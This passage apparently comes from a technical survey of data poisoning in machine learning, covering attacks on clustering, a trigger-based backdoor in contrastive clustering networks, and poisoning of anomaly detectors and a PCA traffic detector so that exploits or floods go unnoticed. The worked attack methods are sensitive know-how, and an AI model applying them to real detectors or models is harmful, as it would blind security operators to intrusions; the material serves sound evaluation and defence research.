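The re-tuned $\lambda$ grew with the amount of poison on all three tasks. A large penalty keeps the weights small, which limits how far the attack samples can shift the boundary between the classes, but it also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Re-tuning selects a large penalty only when it suits the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that the feature-selection attacks of Xiao and colleagues gave an overly pessimistic picture of regularised models because $\lambda$ was fixed.

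Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' 2023 paper extends the experiments to deep networks and to a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They again found that re-tuning limited the damage. In deep networks, the attack could affect the later layers more strongly, and giving each layer its own penalty could help.

The same caution applies to the regression results. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the clean data and kept it fixed. When they set it to 0.1 for the house prices, their method's advantage over the earlier one on new data grew to between 11% and 31%. They acknowledge that $\lambda$ strongly affects the attacks and leave re-tuning it to future work. Their ranking of the two methods may hold for a learner that re-tunes $\lambda$, but the size of the gap probably won't.

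An evaluator can use an attack optimised for a fixed $\lambda$ to bound the worst-case validation loss for a learner that re-tunes $\lambda$ on the same validation data with the attack samples in place. The loss that the attack causes at the fixed $\lambda$ is an upper bound if the search found the true maximum, because the learner could always keep that $\lambda$. The loss after re-tuning is a lower bound, because an attacker who anticipated the re-tuning might cause a higher loss. In the hand example, the upper bound is 1.37 and the lower bound is 1.25.

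This reasoning and the benefit of re-tuning both depend on validation data that the attacker hasn't touched. A learner without trusted data often uses cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training set and tunes $\lambda$ on the part left out. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* points out that when the training set is poisoned, attack samples end up on both sides of every split. The learner may then pick a $\lambda$ that fits the poison well, and the attack can do more damage than the evaluator measured with a fixed $\lambda$.

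## Applying the problem to clustering

Security analysts use clustering to group similar malware into families, because a signature that recognises one member of a family may catch the others. The attacker's optimisation problem for classifiers doesn't carry over directly to clustering, because without labels there is no validation loss for her to raise. Clustering also usually has no test phase. It groups the input data, and she can influence the result only by changing that data.

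### Measuring how much a clustering changes

In their 2013 paper on clustering, Biggio and colleagues replace the validation loss with a distance between two clusterings of the original samples. The algorithm produces the first clustering from the original samples alone, and the second from the original and attack samples together.

Comparing cluster numbers would not work, because the algorithm may number the same clusters differently or find more of them. The distance compares pairs of samples instead. Let $Y$ be a matrix with a row for each original sample, a column for each cluster, and a 1 wherever a sample belongs to a cluster. The entry of $YY^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is then 1 if samples $i$ and $j$ share a cluster and 0 if they don't. With $Y'$ for the clustering after the attack, the objective is

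$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta) = d_c(Y, Y') = \lVert YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top \rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm, marked $F$, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The subscript in the distance $d_c$ does not refer to the attack samples $\mathcal{D}_c$. The matrix $Y'$ has no rows for the attack samples, so they affect the distance only by changing how the other samples are clustered.

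Every entry of the difference is 0, 1 or −1, so the square of $d_c$ is the number of ordered pairs whose grouping changed, which counts each pair of samples twice. The papers wrongly describe $d_c$ itself as this count. The square root doesn't affect which attack is best, but it matters when reading a plot, because doubling $d_c$ means that four times as many pairs changed.

The objective also measures change rather than harm. If the original clustering was poor, an attack could score highly by improving it. An evaluator who knows the true groups of some samples should check the poisoned clustering against them.

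Biggio and colleagues define two attacks. In *poisoning*, the attacker wants to spoil the whole clustering. In *obfuscation*, she wants to hide particular samples in an existing cluster without changing the rest of the clustering.

| | Poisoning | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of goal | availability, indiscriminate | integrity, targeted |
| Starting samples $\mathcal{D}_c$ | none | the samples to hide |
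| Modification space $\Phi$ | up to $m$ samples inside a box | each sample moves at most $d_{\max}$ |
| Objective | $d_c(Y, Y')$ | $-d_c(Y^t, Y')$ |

For obfuscation, $Y^t$ is the clustering the attacker wants, which keeps the original clusters and assigns her samples to the clusters she chooses. Both matrices now include the attack samples, because her goal depends on where they are placed.

### An example with four points

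Biggio and colleagues tested both attacks on *single-linkage clustering*, which starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. To get the final clusters, one chooses a *cut height* and undoes every merger above it.

Given the points 0, 1, 4 and 5, the algorithm merges 0 with 1 and 4 with 5 at a distance of 1, then merges the two pairs at a distance of 3. A cut at height 2 gives the clusters {0, 1} and {4, 5}.

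An attacker adds one point at 2.5. It is 1.5 away from both 1 and 4, so all the points now merge below the cut. The two matrices for the original points are

$$YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y'Y'^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

They differ in eight entries, so $d_c = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. Four pairs of points changed their grouping.

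Now suppose the algorithm chooses the cut that best preserves the old clusters after the attack. A cut between 1 and 1.5 gives {0, 1}, {2.5} and {4, 5}, so the added point leaves the old clusters unchanged.

With two added points, at 2 and 3, every point is exactly 1 away from its neighbours. The algorithm can then only put everything into one cluster or make every point a separate cluster. The first option is 2.83 away from the old clustering. The second separates 0 from 1 and 4 from 5, which changes two pairs, or four entries, and gives $d_c = 2$. The algorithm therefore splits the data into single points.

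| Added points | Cut | Clusters of the original points | $d_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | fixed at 2 | {0, 1, 4, 5} | 2.83 |
| 2.5 | chosen after the attack | {0, 1}, {4, 5} | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | fixed at 2 | {0, 1, 4, 5} | 2.83 |
| 2 and 3 | chosen after the attack | {0}, {1}, {4}, {5} | 2 |

No attack can push $d_c$ above 2 when the algorithm chooses the cut, because the algorithm can always choose single-point clusters. The pair (2, 3) is therefore an optimal attack strategy.

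Filling a gap of length $g$ with links no longer than $\ell$ takes $\lceil g/\ell \rceil - 1$ evenly spaced points, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $\ell$ is the cut height if the cut is fixed in advance, or the longest link inside the clusters if the algorithm chooses the cut after the attack. In the second case, any cut that breaks the chain also splits a cluster.

The same points illustrate obfuscation. Suppose the cut is fixed at 2 and the attacker wants to hide a sample at 8 in the cluster {4, 5}. She must move the sample to 7 to bring it within 2 of the point 5, so she succeeds if $d_{\max}$ is at least 1.

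### Bridges instead of gradients

The search methods used to attack classifiers follow a gradient, but the gradient of this objective doesn't help. With the cut fixed at 2, adding one point gives $d_c = 2.83$ if the point lies from 2 to 3 and $d_c = 0$ otherwise. The slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Most clustering algorithms behave this way because a sample either changes cluster or doesn't.

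*Convex clustering*, which finds clusters by minimising a convex function, is easier to analyse. *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (2025) uses it as the case study for analysing perturbations. Even with convex clustering, the clusters can change abruptly while the underlying solution changes smoothly.

An attacker can also treat the algorithm as a black box, try many random changes and keep the best. This works for any algorithm but takes a very large number of clustering runs. Biggio and colleagues therefore designed a heuristic for single linkage. If the current clustering has $k$ clusters, the cut has removed $k - 1$ links between them. The midpoint of each removed link is a possible *bridge*, so the attacker considers only $k - 1$ positions for her next sample. In 2008, Dutrisac and Skillicorn had already proposed placing points between clusters to merge them.

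The heuristic has three versions, which differ in how they choose among the bridges:

| Version | How it scores a bridge | Clustering runs to choose a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Best | adds the sample and runs the algorithm | $k - 1$ |
| Hard | assumes that the two neighbouring clusters merge | none |
| Soft | as Hard, but gives each sample a probability of belonging to each cluster | none |

The soft version addresses a weakness of adding samples one at a time. When two large clusters are too far apart for a single sample to connect, the first sample of a longer bridge appears worthless. Because probabilities change gradually, the soft version can assign that first sample some value.

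The four points show that the heuristic can miss the optimal attack. If the algorithm chooses its cut after each addition, the first bridge goes at 2.5, the midpoint of the only removed link (from 1 to 4), and has no effect. The next candidates are 1.75 and 3.25, and the attacker must add both before the algorithm has to split the data into single points. She therefore uses three samples to reach $d_c = 2$, while the optimal attack uses two.

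### Poisoning experiments on three datasets

Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge and that the algorithm used the cut that best preserved the clean clustering. A real algorithm couldn't apply this rule, because it has no access to the clean clustering. They chose the rule because it is the least favourable to the attacker. Any other allowed cut would do at least as much damage with the same attack samples.

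The first dataset was artificial, with 80 points in two dimensions and four clusters. The second described 475 malware samples by six features of their web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The third held 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, 330 of each, with all 784 pixels as features. The attacker could add 20 samples to the first dataset, 25 to the second and 10 to the third. All results are averages over five runs.

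*Split* is the number of final clusters that contain samples from a given original cluster. *Merge* is the number of original clusters that have samples in a given final cluster. Both are 1 if the clustering did not change.

| Attack | Artificial, 20% poisoned: Split / Merge | Malware, 5%: Split / Merge | Digits, 1%: Split / Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
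| Best of $k - 1$ random points | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |

The paper's formulas define Split and Merge as maximums over the clusters, but the reported values fit averages. On the digits, three original clusters with an average Split of 34.0 give 102 overlaps between original and final clusters, and so do 100 final clusters with an average Merge of 1.02. For the malware data, the paper gives nine original clusters in one place and three in another, and the same calculation supports nine. A Split of 2.76 and a Merge of 1.12 imply about 22 final clusters if there were nine original ones, which matches the 20 to 25 in the text, but only about seven if there were three.

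The strongest attacks mainly broke clusters up, although the bridges were meant to merge them. As with the four points, once a chain of attack samples connects two clusters, the algorithm can keep them apart only by cutting so low that it also breaks links inside them. With several clusters, breaking those links changes fewer pairs than merging the clusters. Splitting the three digit clusters into single images would change 325,710 ordered pairs, compared with 653,400 for merging them all.

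On the digits, two poisoning images (a poisoning fraction of 0.2%) were enough to push the number of clusters to 100, the most the experiment allowed. The first bridges looked like blends of a 0 and a 6 and of a 1 and a 6. The final clusters were almost pure, so an analyst would find few 0s among the 6s but would see each digit split into about 34 groups. The limit of 100 clusters contributes to the measured damage, because the algorithm picks the best available cut and allowing more clusters could only have lowered $d_c$.

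Random samples did not affect the clustering of the digits, because a random image in a 784-dimensional space is far from everything else and forms its own cluster. A test with random noise would have suggested that this clustering was very robust, even though two well-placed images were enough to break it.

On the malware data, Bridge (Soft) began to outperform Bridge (Best) as the number of attack samples grew, although it never ran the clustering algorithm to choose a sample. Bridge (Best) tests every bridge to find the best next sample, but that sample might not belong to the best set. The differences between the hard and soft versions are too small to rank them after five runs.

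### A malware tool with a fixed cut

In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. Malheur records the system calls each program makes and gives every kind of call a feature, which is zero if the call doesn't occur. It then scales each feature vector to length 1. Biggio and colleagues calibrated the cut on one half of the data and poisoned the other half, assuming the attacker knew the cut.

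With the cut set in advance, the clusters merged instead of breaking up, as they do in the example with one point at 2.5. On the dataset that Malheur's developers had used, adding 2% attack samples reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and adding 5% left a single cluster. An attacker who doesn't know the cut can assume a lower one and place her samples closer together, which requires more samples.

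The attack samples had to be working malware, so the attacker could only add behaviour to existing programs and couldn't always reach the midpoint between two of them. Suppose one program makes only the first of two calls and another makes only the second. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. A program that makes both calls has the vector (0.71, 0.71) and is 0.77 away from each, while a true midpoint would be 0.71 away. In other cases, the bridge is further from both programs than they are from each other, so it doesn't help connect them.

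This probably limited the attack on a second dataset, which contained 657 newer samples from five malware families. The attack stopped making progress before all the clusters merged, because the remaining bridges were too far from the clusters they were meant to connect. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of features left the attacker fewer options. That explanation is uncertain, since the number of features differed only slightly between the two datasets (78 and 85).

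Even so, the objective reached 250 on this dataset. By the definition of $d_c$, this means that $250^2 = 62{,}500$ ordered pairs of samples changed their grouping, or 31,250 unordered pairs. That is about 58% of the 53,956 pairs that the 329 samples form. The paper instead takes 250 to be the number of pairs that changed.

The study also checked whether $d_c$ was a good stand-in for real damage, and for this tool at least, it was. One version of the attack chose its bridges by how much they reduced the agreement between the clusters and the known malware families. The versions that maximised $d_c$, without using the families, reduced this agreement about as much.

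### Hiding samples, and a search that got worse

To test an obfuscation attack, Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3 to the 990 images of 0s, 1s and 6s. The attacker wanted the 3s to join the cluster of 6s without changing the other clusters. The algorithm again chose its cut to counter the attack, this time by keeping the clustering as close as possible to the one with unmodified 3s.

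The heuristic moves each 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6, until it has moved by $d_{\max}$ or reached the 6. When $d_{\max}$ was small, the algorithm kept the 3s apart from the 6s, partly by splitting the 3s into two or three clusters. When $d_{\max}$ was between about 3 and 4, the attacker almost completely achieved her goal, and many of the altered images still looked like a 3. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 4 is equivalent to changing 16 of the 784 pixels from black to white.

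The attack became less effective above 4. The number of clusters rose from three back to four, and some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. Biggio and colleagues explain that some altered images had served as bridges between the 6s and the remaining 3s. When the heuristic moved these images further towards the 6s, they no longer connected the two groups.

The attacker's true maximum cannot fall when the limit rises, because the images that succeeded under the smaller limit are still allowed. The drop here comes from the heuristic, which always moves each image as far as it can and so never tests those earlier images. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by rescoring the best set from each smaller limit at the larger one.

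The explanation also suggests a stronger attack. If a few images are enough to connect the 3s with the 6s, the attacker could turn just a few of her samples into bridges and leave the rest unchanged. Biggio and colleagues left this for future work.

### What carries over to other algorithms

Single linkage is an easy target because one pair of close samples can merge two clusters of any size. Biggio and colleagues warn against applying their results to other algorithms. They expect methods based on averages, such as k-means, to resist poisoning better, though not necessarily obfuscation. *K-means* divides the data among $k$ centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from the samples to their centres, and each centre is the mean of its samples.

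With $k = 2$, the points 0, 1, 4 and 5 again form the clusters {0, 1} and {4, 5}. If the attacker adds 2 and 3, which broke the single-linkage clustering, the best k-means solution is {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The original points keep their grouping, so $d_c = 0$. If the attacker instead adds one point at 10, that point gets its own cluster and the original four are grouped together, which gives $d_c = 2.83$. The worst case for k-means therefore depends on how far away the box lets the attacker place a point.

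Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, tested a weaker attacker on k-means. She can't add samples, but she may alter one within limits that keep it from becoming an outlier. She has the data and can run the clustering algorithm, but doesn't know which algorithm it is. The objective is the same Frobenius distance, and the search uses no derivatives. The attack alters the sample in one cluster that lies closest to the centre of the other.

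On 140 wheat seeds, two samples changed cluster. On 400 recordings of hand postures, five did. Both counts include the altered sample, so the attack moved one and four other samples. The paper's proof that such an attack can work on k-means also indicates why the effect is small. When a sample $x$ leaves a cluster with $n_1$ samples and mean $c_1$, the mean moves by

$$\frac{\lVert x - c_1 \rVert}{n_1 - 1}$$

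The cluster that lost samples in the hand-posture test had 209 members, so its mean moved by only 1/208 of the distance between $x$ and the old mean. With a shift this small, only samples very close to the boundary can change clusters. Cluster size does not limit the effect in this way in single linkage.

The attack did more damage to *Ward's method*, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the total squared distance from the cluster means. Out of 354 to 400 images of digits, between 2 and 24 changed cluster.

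Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, found stronger attacks in some of the same tests. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes earlier attempts. For Ward's method on the digits 2 and 3, Chhabra and colleagues had moved two images by altering one. The genetic algorithm moved 12 under the same limit on each pixel, and changed about 30 pixels instead of 413. The worst case for the digits was therefore at least six times the earlier result. On k-means, the genetic algorithm matched the earlier attack's results of two and five moved samples, but with smaller changes.

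Cinà and colleagues prove that their algorithm will almost surely find the best attack if it runs forever, but their experiments stopped after 110 clustering runs. To save time, they also restricted the search to changes in the direction of the target cluster, and they note that the best attack in this smaller space may be weaker than the best attack overall. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the proof to show that an actual test found the best attack.

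Larger experiments altered many samples at once and attacked k-means, Ward's method and *spectral clustering*, which groups samples using the eigenvectors of a matrix of their similarities. On images of boots and shirts, the agreement between the clusterings before and after the attack fell steadily for all three methods as the attack grew stronger. K-means was more robust than spectral clustering. The attack also worked when it was prepared on one set of images and applied to another set from the same source.

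These results show that the vulnerability isn't limited to single linkage, but part of the fall comes from the altered images themselves changing cluster. The comparison included those images, and at the highest strength the attacker altered up to 60% of one of the two clusters, or about 30% of all the images.

The objective seems to transfer well. Cinà and colleagues tried the Frobenius distance and two standard measures of agreement between clusterings as the attacker's objective, and found no substantial difference. The bridge heuristic transfers only to algorithms that build clusters by linking close neighbours, such as DBSCAN, which joins samples in dense regions. Cinà and colleagues mention an attack on DBSCAN that merges clusters the attacker chooses.

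### When clustering has a test phase again

Some recent methods train a neural network to assign images to clusters, and then use it on new images. This restores the test phase, so a backdoor is possible again. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that learn to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same image, such as different crops, and to assign both to the same cluster. If a small patch remains in both copies, it helps the network match them, so the network learns to rely on it.

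They put such patches, the triggers, on 5% to 20% of the training images, with a different trigger for each class. They then tested the network on images with a trigger from the wrong class. The table shows the adjusted Rand index, which compares how two clusterings group pairs of samples and corrects for chance. Here it compares the clusters with the true classes, and 100 is perfect agreement. Each cell gives the value for clean images and then for images with a trigger:

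| Poisoning fraction | ImageNet-10 (ten kinds of object) | ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) | STL-10 (ten kinds of object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.5 / 81.8 | 24.0 / 23.0 | 60.8 / 59.6 |
| 5% | 81.9 / 75.3 | 25.3 / 10.0 | 63.6 / 5.6 |
| 10% | 82.1 / 51.7 | 23.1 / 2.1 | 61.6 / 17.6 |
| 20% | 86.2 / 32.6 | 24.7 / 2.1 | 61.6 / 11.2 |

The first row shows that the triggers barely affect a network trained on clean data. The poisoned networks still group clean images about as well as before, so a test on clean images would miss the attack.

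The paper's accuracy figures are less reliable than the adjusted Rand index because accuracy, unlike the index, depends on how clusters are matched to classes. On STL-10, accuracy falls as low as 8.4% for images with a trigger, but the best match of ten clusters to ten classes always gets at least 10% of the images right. The researchers may have kept the match from the clean images, which would count a class as wrong even if it had moved intact to another cluster.

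The attacker also knew more than the paper's threat model allows. Under that model she has no labels, but she needs them to assign a trigger to each class. When only one class of ImageNet-10 carried a trigger, the index for triggered images fell to 64.3, compared with 51.7 when every class carried one.

Zhou and colleagues tried a few triggers but did not search for the best one, so stronger attacks may exist. At 10% poisoning on ImageNet-10, a patch 50 pixels wide lowered the index to 51.7, while patches of 40 and 60 pixels lowered it only to 68.8 and 67.0. This doesn't conflict with the rule that a larger modification space can't weaken the best attack, because each test fixed the patch size instead of allowing any size up to a limit.

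As a defence, they retrained the poisoned network to imitate a clean one on a small set of trusted images. This raised the index for triggered images from 51.7 to 74.8, still below the 82.1 for clean images. The defence requires a network trained on clean data, and an operator who has one could use it instead of the poisoned one.

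## Applying the problem to other unsupervised training

Biggio and Roli state their version of the problem for supervised learning only, and refer readers to other work for clustering and feature selection. The formula also fits anomaly detectors, topic models and networks that learn to represent images without labels. As in clustering, the attacker has no validation loss to raise, so she needs a different score to optimise for each learner.

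### Dragging the centre of an anomaly detector

Barreno and colleagues' anomaly detector is a *centroid detector*, which accepts only inputs inside a sphere of radius $r$ around the mean $c$ of its training points. Intrusion detection systems use such detectors to spot unusual requests to a server. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that updates its mean after every point it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request $A$ that lies outside the sphere.

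She can send new points but can't alter old ones. Kloft and Laskov assume that she always knows the current centre, because anyone who can watch the traffic to the same server can train nearly the same model. Her objective is the displacement of the centre towards $A$, measured in radii:

$$D = \frac{(c' - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

Here $c_0$ is the original centre, $c'$ is the new one, and $a$ is a vector of length 1 that points from $c_0$ to $A$. Only movement along $a$ increases $D$. If $A$ lies 1.18 radii from the original centre, the detector accepts it once $D$ reaches 0.18.

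The detector must accept each attack point $x$, which restricts the modification space to points satisfying $\lVert x - c \rVert \le r$. Barreno and colleagues found that the best single step is to place the point on the surface of the sphere in the direction of $A$, which in this notation is $x = c + ra$.

How far this gets her depends on what the detector forgets. Normal traffic changes over time, so many detectors keep a window of $n$ points and drop one whenever a new one arrives. The simplest rule, *average-out*, removes one point's worth of the old mean:

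$$c' = c + \tfrac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

Each attack point then moves the centre by $r/n$, and $i$ points give $D = i/n$. Under this rule, repeating the best single step is also the best long-term plan. With 100 points at the start, the attacker needs at least this many of her own:

| Displacement in radii | Detector that keeps every point | Average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
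| 2 | 639 | 200 |

When a detector keeps every training point, as Barreno and colleagues' does, an attacker needs many more poisoned points to reach a distant target than if some points were discarded, but only slightly more to reach a near one. The exploits in Kloft and Laskov's tests were near targets, only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere.

A less predictable rule, *nearest-out*, drops the old point closest to the new one. It looks safer because an attack point mostly replaces something similar to itself. For each old point $x_i$, the attacker now has to solve

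$$\max_x\ (x - x_i)\cdot a \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert x - x_i\rVert \le \lVert x - x_j\rVert \text{ for all } j, \quad \lVert x - c\rVert \le r$$

and then choose the $x_i$ with the largest gain. The first constraint ensures that $x_i$ is the point the detector drops. Standard solvers handle this problem efficiently.

In a simple example of the attack, the window holds −1, 0 and 1, the radius is 2, and the attacker pushes to the right. Ties count in her favour.

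| Step | Number added | Number dropped | Window afterwards | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1, 0, 2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1, 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

Only the first number goes on the edge of the sphere. After three steps the whole window has moved by 1, and the cycle can start again, so the mean advances at a steady pace. Under average-out, three steps would have moved it by 2.

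Kloft and Laskov found the same steady progress in simulations with a window of 100 points and 2 to 100 dimensions. The attack sped up as the number of dimensions rose, until it was about as fast as under average-out. Dropping the nearest point therefore gives little protection in the high-dimensional data that intrusion detectors use.

The solver finds the best single step under this rule, but Kloft and Laskov don't show that a series of such steps is the best one. A step may hinder later ones by leaving an old point so far behind that it isn't the nearest neighbour of any acceptable new point. The old point then stays in the window and holds the mean back. Kloft and Laskov override the best step when this is about to happen.

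Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of exploit. With a window of 250 requests, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the window. The attack progressed about half as fast as under average-out. They attribute the difference to the approximations they needed to turn feature vectors into actual requests.

### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

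So far every new point has come from the attacker. Now suppose that she sends a share $\nu$ of the points and that the rest are normal, with an average at the original centre. Under average-out, the mean eventually settles at the average of what arrives. Her points arrive one radius beyond the current centre, at $D + 1$, while the normal points average 0. This gives

$$D = \nu(D + 1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1 - \nu}$$

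Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement climbs towards this value and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts.

| Attacker's share of the traffic | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected displacement, in radii | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.25 | 1 |

If the attacker's points had to stay within one radius of the original centre, the limit would be $\nu$. She gets further because the sphere her points must stay inside moves as they shift the centre.

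Solving for $\nu$ shows that the attacker needs a share $D/(1 + D)$ of the traffic to reach a given target. For the 20 exploits, this share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of an exploit for which the formula gave 15.2%, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. An operator can compare these figures with the share of traffic an outsider could plausibly send, which may be well below 5% on a busy site.

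The formula gives an average, and single runs vary around it, more so when the window is small. It also assumes that the detector goes on accepting all normal points while its centre moves away from them. In reality it would start to reject some, and rejected points no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov's longer report, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), deals with this by adding a safeguard. The operator monitors the share of normal traffic that the detector rejects, and restores a safe earlier state if it exceeds $\alpha$. The limit then becomes

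$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1 - \nu)}{(1 - \nu)(1 - \alpha)}$$

With $\nu = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5\%$, it is 0.058 instead of 0.053, so the safeguard preserves most of the guarantee.

The proofs for both versions assume that the mean of normal traffic stays at the original centre, but the detector is designed to forget old points because normal traffic drifts. If it drifts towards $A$, the attacker needs a smaller share than the formula gives.

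### Raising the variance that a network detector learns

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, attacked a detector based on *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. The detector monitors traffic volumes on all the links of a large network. It treats the few directions with the greatest variance as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic lies outside them. The attacker plans to flood a victim along one route. During the training week, she adds traffic on that route so that PCA treats large swings there as normal.

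Take a network with two links whose traffic varies independently, and a detector that keeps one direction. Link 1 has a variance of 6. Link 2 carries 9 or 11 units equally often, a variance of 1, so the detector keeps the direction of link 1. A flood on link 2 lies entirely outside it and stands out. The attacker may add 4 units to link 2 in half of the time intervals:

| When she adds traffic to link 2 | Average added | Variance of link 2 | Direction the detector keeps |
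|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 | link 1 |
| At random | 2 | 5 | link 1 |
| When link 2 already carries 11 | 2 | 9 | link 2 |

In the last case, a flood on link 2 lies entirely along the direction the detector treats as normal. The amount of traffic added is the same as in the random case, but the variance is higher because the added traffic rises and falls with the existing traffic.

Rubinstein and colleagues used hand-made rules like these, rather than solving an optimisation problem, for two of their three attackers. The first knows nothing about the traffic and adds a fixed amount of it at random times. The second sees the current volume on the link where she enters the network. She adds traffic only when that volume is above a threshold, usually the average, and adds more the further the volume exceeds it.

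The third attacker does have an argmax to solve. She knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and may add traffic anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues call these powers unrealistic and include them to find the limits of the approach. She wants to launch the largest flood that the poisoned detector will miss, given a budget $b$ for added traffic. This problem is too hard to solve analytically, so they replace it with

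$$\max_C\ \lVert (\bar{Y} + C)A_f \rVert_2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert C \rVert_1 \le b, \quad C \ge 0$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the link traffic in each interval with its mean subtracted, $C$ is the traffic the attacker adds, and $A_f$ marks the links on the target route. The score is high when traffic along that route varies widely. To get this form, the researchers had to assume that traffic varies equally in all the directions the detector keeps, which they admit is false in practice. They then maximise the score by gradient ascent, bringing the added traffic back within the budget after each step. Because the score is convex, the ascent may stop at a local maximum rather than the best attack.

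This attacker has access to every link but adds traffic only along the target route. She spreads it over time differently from the second attacker, using her knowledge of the whole network.

The data came from Abilene, a research network in the United States with 12 access points and 144 routes between them. Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one week of measurements, taken every five minutes, and simulated a flood on every route in each of the 2,016 intervals of the following week. They chose the two weeks in which the detector missed the fewest floods without poisoning. When the third attacker raised the average traffic on the links by 10%, the share of missed floods rose tenfold, to 38%. It eventually passed 90%, but that took about 30% more traffic, which they expect an operator to notice. They consider the second attacker more realistic and think she did quite well for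 someone who sees only one link.

They also simulated poisoning that builds up over several weeks, with the detector retrained each week. This achieved miss rates as high as those of the one-week attacks, with far less added traffic. A test covering one training period can therefore overstate how much traffic an attacker needs. The simulation used artificial traffic with a stable weekly pattern, because the detector didn't work consistently from week to week on the real data even without an attack.

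The defence that gives the paper its name replaces variance with a measure based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can't move far, and sets the alarm threshold robustly too. It missed far fewer floods than ordinary PCA under all the poisoning schemes, and performed almost as well as PCA on clean data. But the attacks all aim to raise variance, which this detector doesn't use, so an attacker who optimised against the median-based measure might do better.

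### Choosing the topics a reader will see

*Latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA) sorts the words in a collection of documents into topics. Each topic assigns a probability to each word, and each document is a mixture of topics. An analyst who runs LDA on thousands of letters or news reports usually looks only at the most probable words in each topic.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, ask how an attacker can change the documents as little as possible so that LDA produces the topics she wants the analyst to see. A score that fits this goal is

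$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta) = -d(\varphi^\star, \varphi^t)$$

where $\varphi^\star$ is the topics that LDA learns from the changed documents, $\varphi^t$ is the attacker's target topics, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The wish to change little can enter as a limit on $\Phi$ or as a penalty in the score.

With a single topic, the problem reduces to counting words. Suppose a collection of 100 words contains "health" 30 times and "tax" 20 times, and the attacker wants "tax" to be the most probable word. Replacing "health" with "tax" six times is enough, since it leaves 24 occurrences of "health" and 26 of "tax". If she can only add words, she needs to add "tax" 11 times.

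With several topics, LDA also has to use the documents in which words appear to work out which words belong together. Changing a word in one document can then move other words between topics, so the attacker can no longer find the answer by counting. Mei and Zhu pose the task as a bilevel problem whose inner problem is fitting LDA. They solve it by implicit differentiation, as in their attacks on classifiers, and their experiments show that the poisoning works. Their method finds local optima, so a smaller change to the documents might achieve the same result.

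Testing a topic model poses two further difficulties. LDA returns its topics in no fixed order, so scoring requires matching each target to the closest learned topic. Different starting values can also lead to different solutions, so an evaluator should repeat the fitting several times, as with random seeds for language models.

*EvaLDA* proves that optimising changes to a document after LDA has been trained is NP-hard, even though this task looks easier than poisoning. Because the proof concerns evasion, it doesn't establish how hard poisoning is, but it makes an exact method for large collections seem unlikely.

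### Encoders that never see the later task

*Self-supervised learning* trains a network on unlabelled data, using a task built from the data itself. One form is *contrastive learning*, which Zhou and colleagues used in their clustering networks to match altered copies of the same image. Many versions also push the representations of different images apart. Other people then use the trained network, called an *encoder*, to produce representations for their own tasks, often by training a simple classifier on those representations with a few labelled images.

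An attacker who wants to make the encoder useless has to score it on such a task, because the contrastive loss doesn't measure how useful it is. Suppose an encoder places four images, two of cats and two of dogs, at equal distances around a circle. If their order is cat, cat, dog, dog, a straight line can separate the cats from the dogs. If it is cat, dog, cat, dog, no straight line can, and a linear classifier gets at least one image wrong. The contrastive loss is the same in both cases, because it depends on the distances between the images and not on their labels.

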